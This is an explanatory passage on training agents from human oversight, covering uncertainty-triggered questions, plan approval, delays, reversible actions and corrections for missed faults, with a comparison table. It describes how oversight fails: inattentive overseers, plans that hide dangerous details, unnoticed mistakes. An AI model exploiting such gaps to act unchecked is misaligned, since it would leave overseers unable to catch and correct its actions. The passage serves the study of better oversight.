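Asking only when the agent is unsure saves effort, as the cup-sorting experiment showed, but it can leave mistakes uncorrected when the agent is confident. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' robot stopped asking about a state once any action there had received more "good" verdicts than "bad" ones, so a single mistaken "good" could end the questions about that state. A few random checks would give the teacher another chance to notice the mistake.

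### Fewer decisions and more time

Where an overseer approves too many small actions, designers can group them into plans. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but that doesn't show that they notice more faults in plans. In Yan's experiment, people who got fewer prompts didn't answer them more carefully. A plan can also omit the dangerous detail. "Install the project's dependencies" sounds as harmless as a request to run setup.py, and approving the plan shouldn't count as approving everything the script does.

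When an action is over too quickly for a person to correct it, designers can add a delay beforehand, like the two seconds that SPARC's robot waited before each action. Korkmaz and Bıyık consider it unrealistic for a robot to check every action with a person, but it could pause before only the risky ones. A car can't stop in the middle of a junction to ask permission, but it can approach more slowly to give the engineer more time to react.

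Making actions reversible gives users time to object after the action. A coding agent could work on a copy of the user's project, or move files to a holding folder for a week instead of deleting them. The training software should wait until the week is over before it labels the deletion. Even then, silence may mean only that the user hasn't needed the file yet. Reversibility limits the damage from a missed fault, but it doesn't prompt anyone to check for faults.

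### Comparing and combining the remedies

| Remedy | What designers must know | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling interventions (MILE) | The effort of stepping in, and what the overseer expects | Silence about faults too small to be worth correcting | Inattention, stalled progress and misplaced trust |
| Counting only watched silence | When the overseer was watching | Absence and looking away | Faults she looked at but didn't notice |
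| Dividing by the detection rate | The rate for each kind of fault | Faults that she misses unevenly | Faults nobody detects, and a lot of noise at low rates |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Which features affect detection | Missed faults labelled as acceptable | Unwatched behaviour and false alarms |
| Scoring with a value estimate (RECAP) | Whether each attempt succeeded | Fumbling and stalling that drew no correction | Harm that doesn't affect the recorded result |
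| Reviewing a random sample | The chance of review for each case | Selective monitoring | Very rare faults, and those reviewers can't recognise |
| Approving plans | Which decisions belong together | Too many prompts | Dangerous details the plan omits |
| Delaying or reversing actions | Which actions are risky | Reaction delay | Faults nobody looks for |

Designers will often want several of these at once, since the engineer in the learning car may be slow, distracted and tolerant of harsh braking in the same ten minutes. But designers need to avoid correcting for the same lapse twice. If the engineer watches the road 70% of the time and catches 90% of faults while watching, she catches 63% of all faults. The software should divide each penalty by 63% if it learns from the whole drive, but by 90% if it has already discarded the stretches she didn't watch. Using 63% in the second case would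 make every penalty 43% too large, and the car could become too cautious to pull out at a junction.
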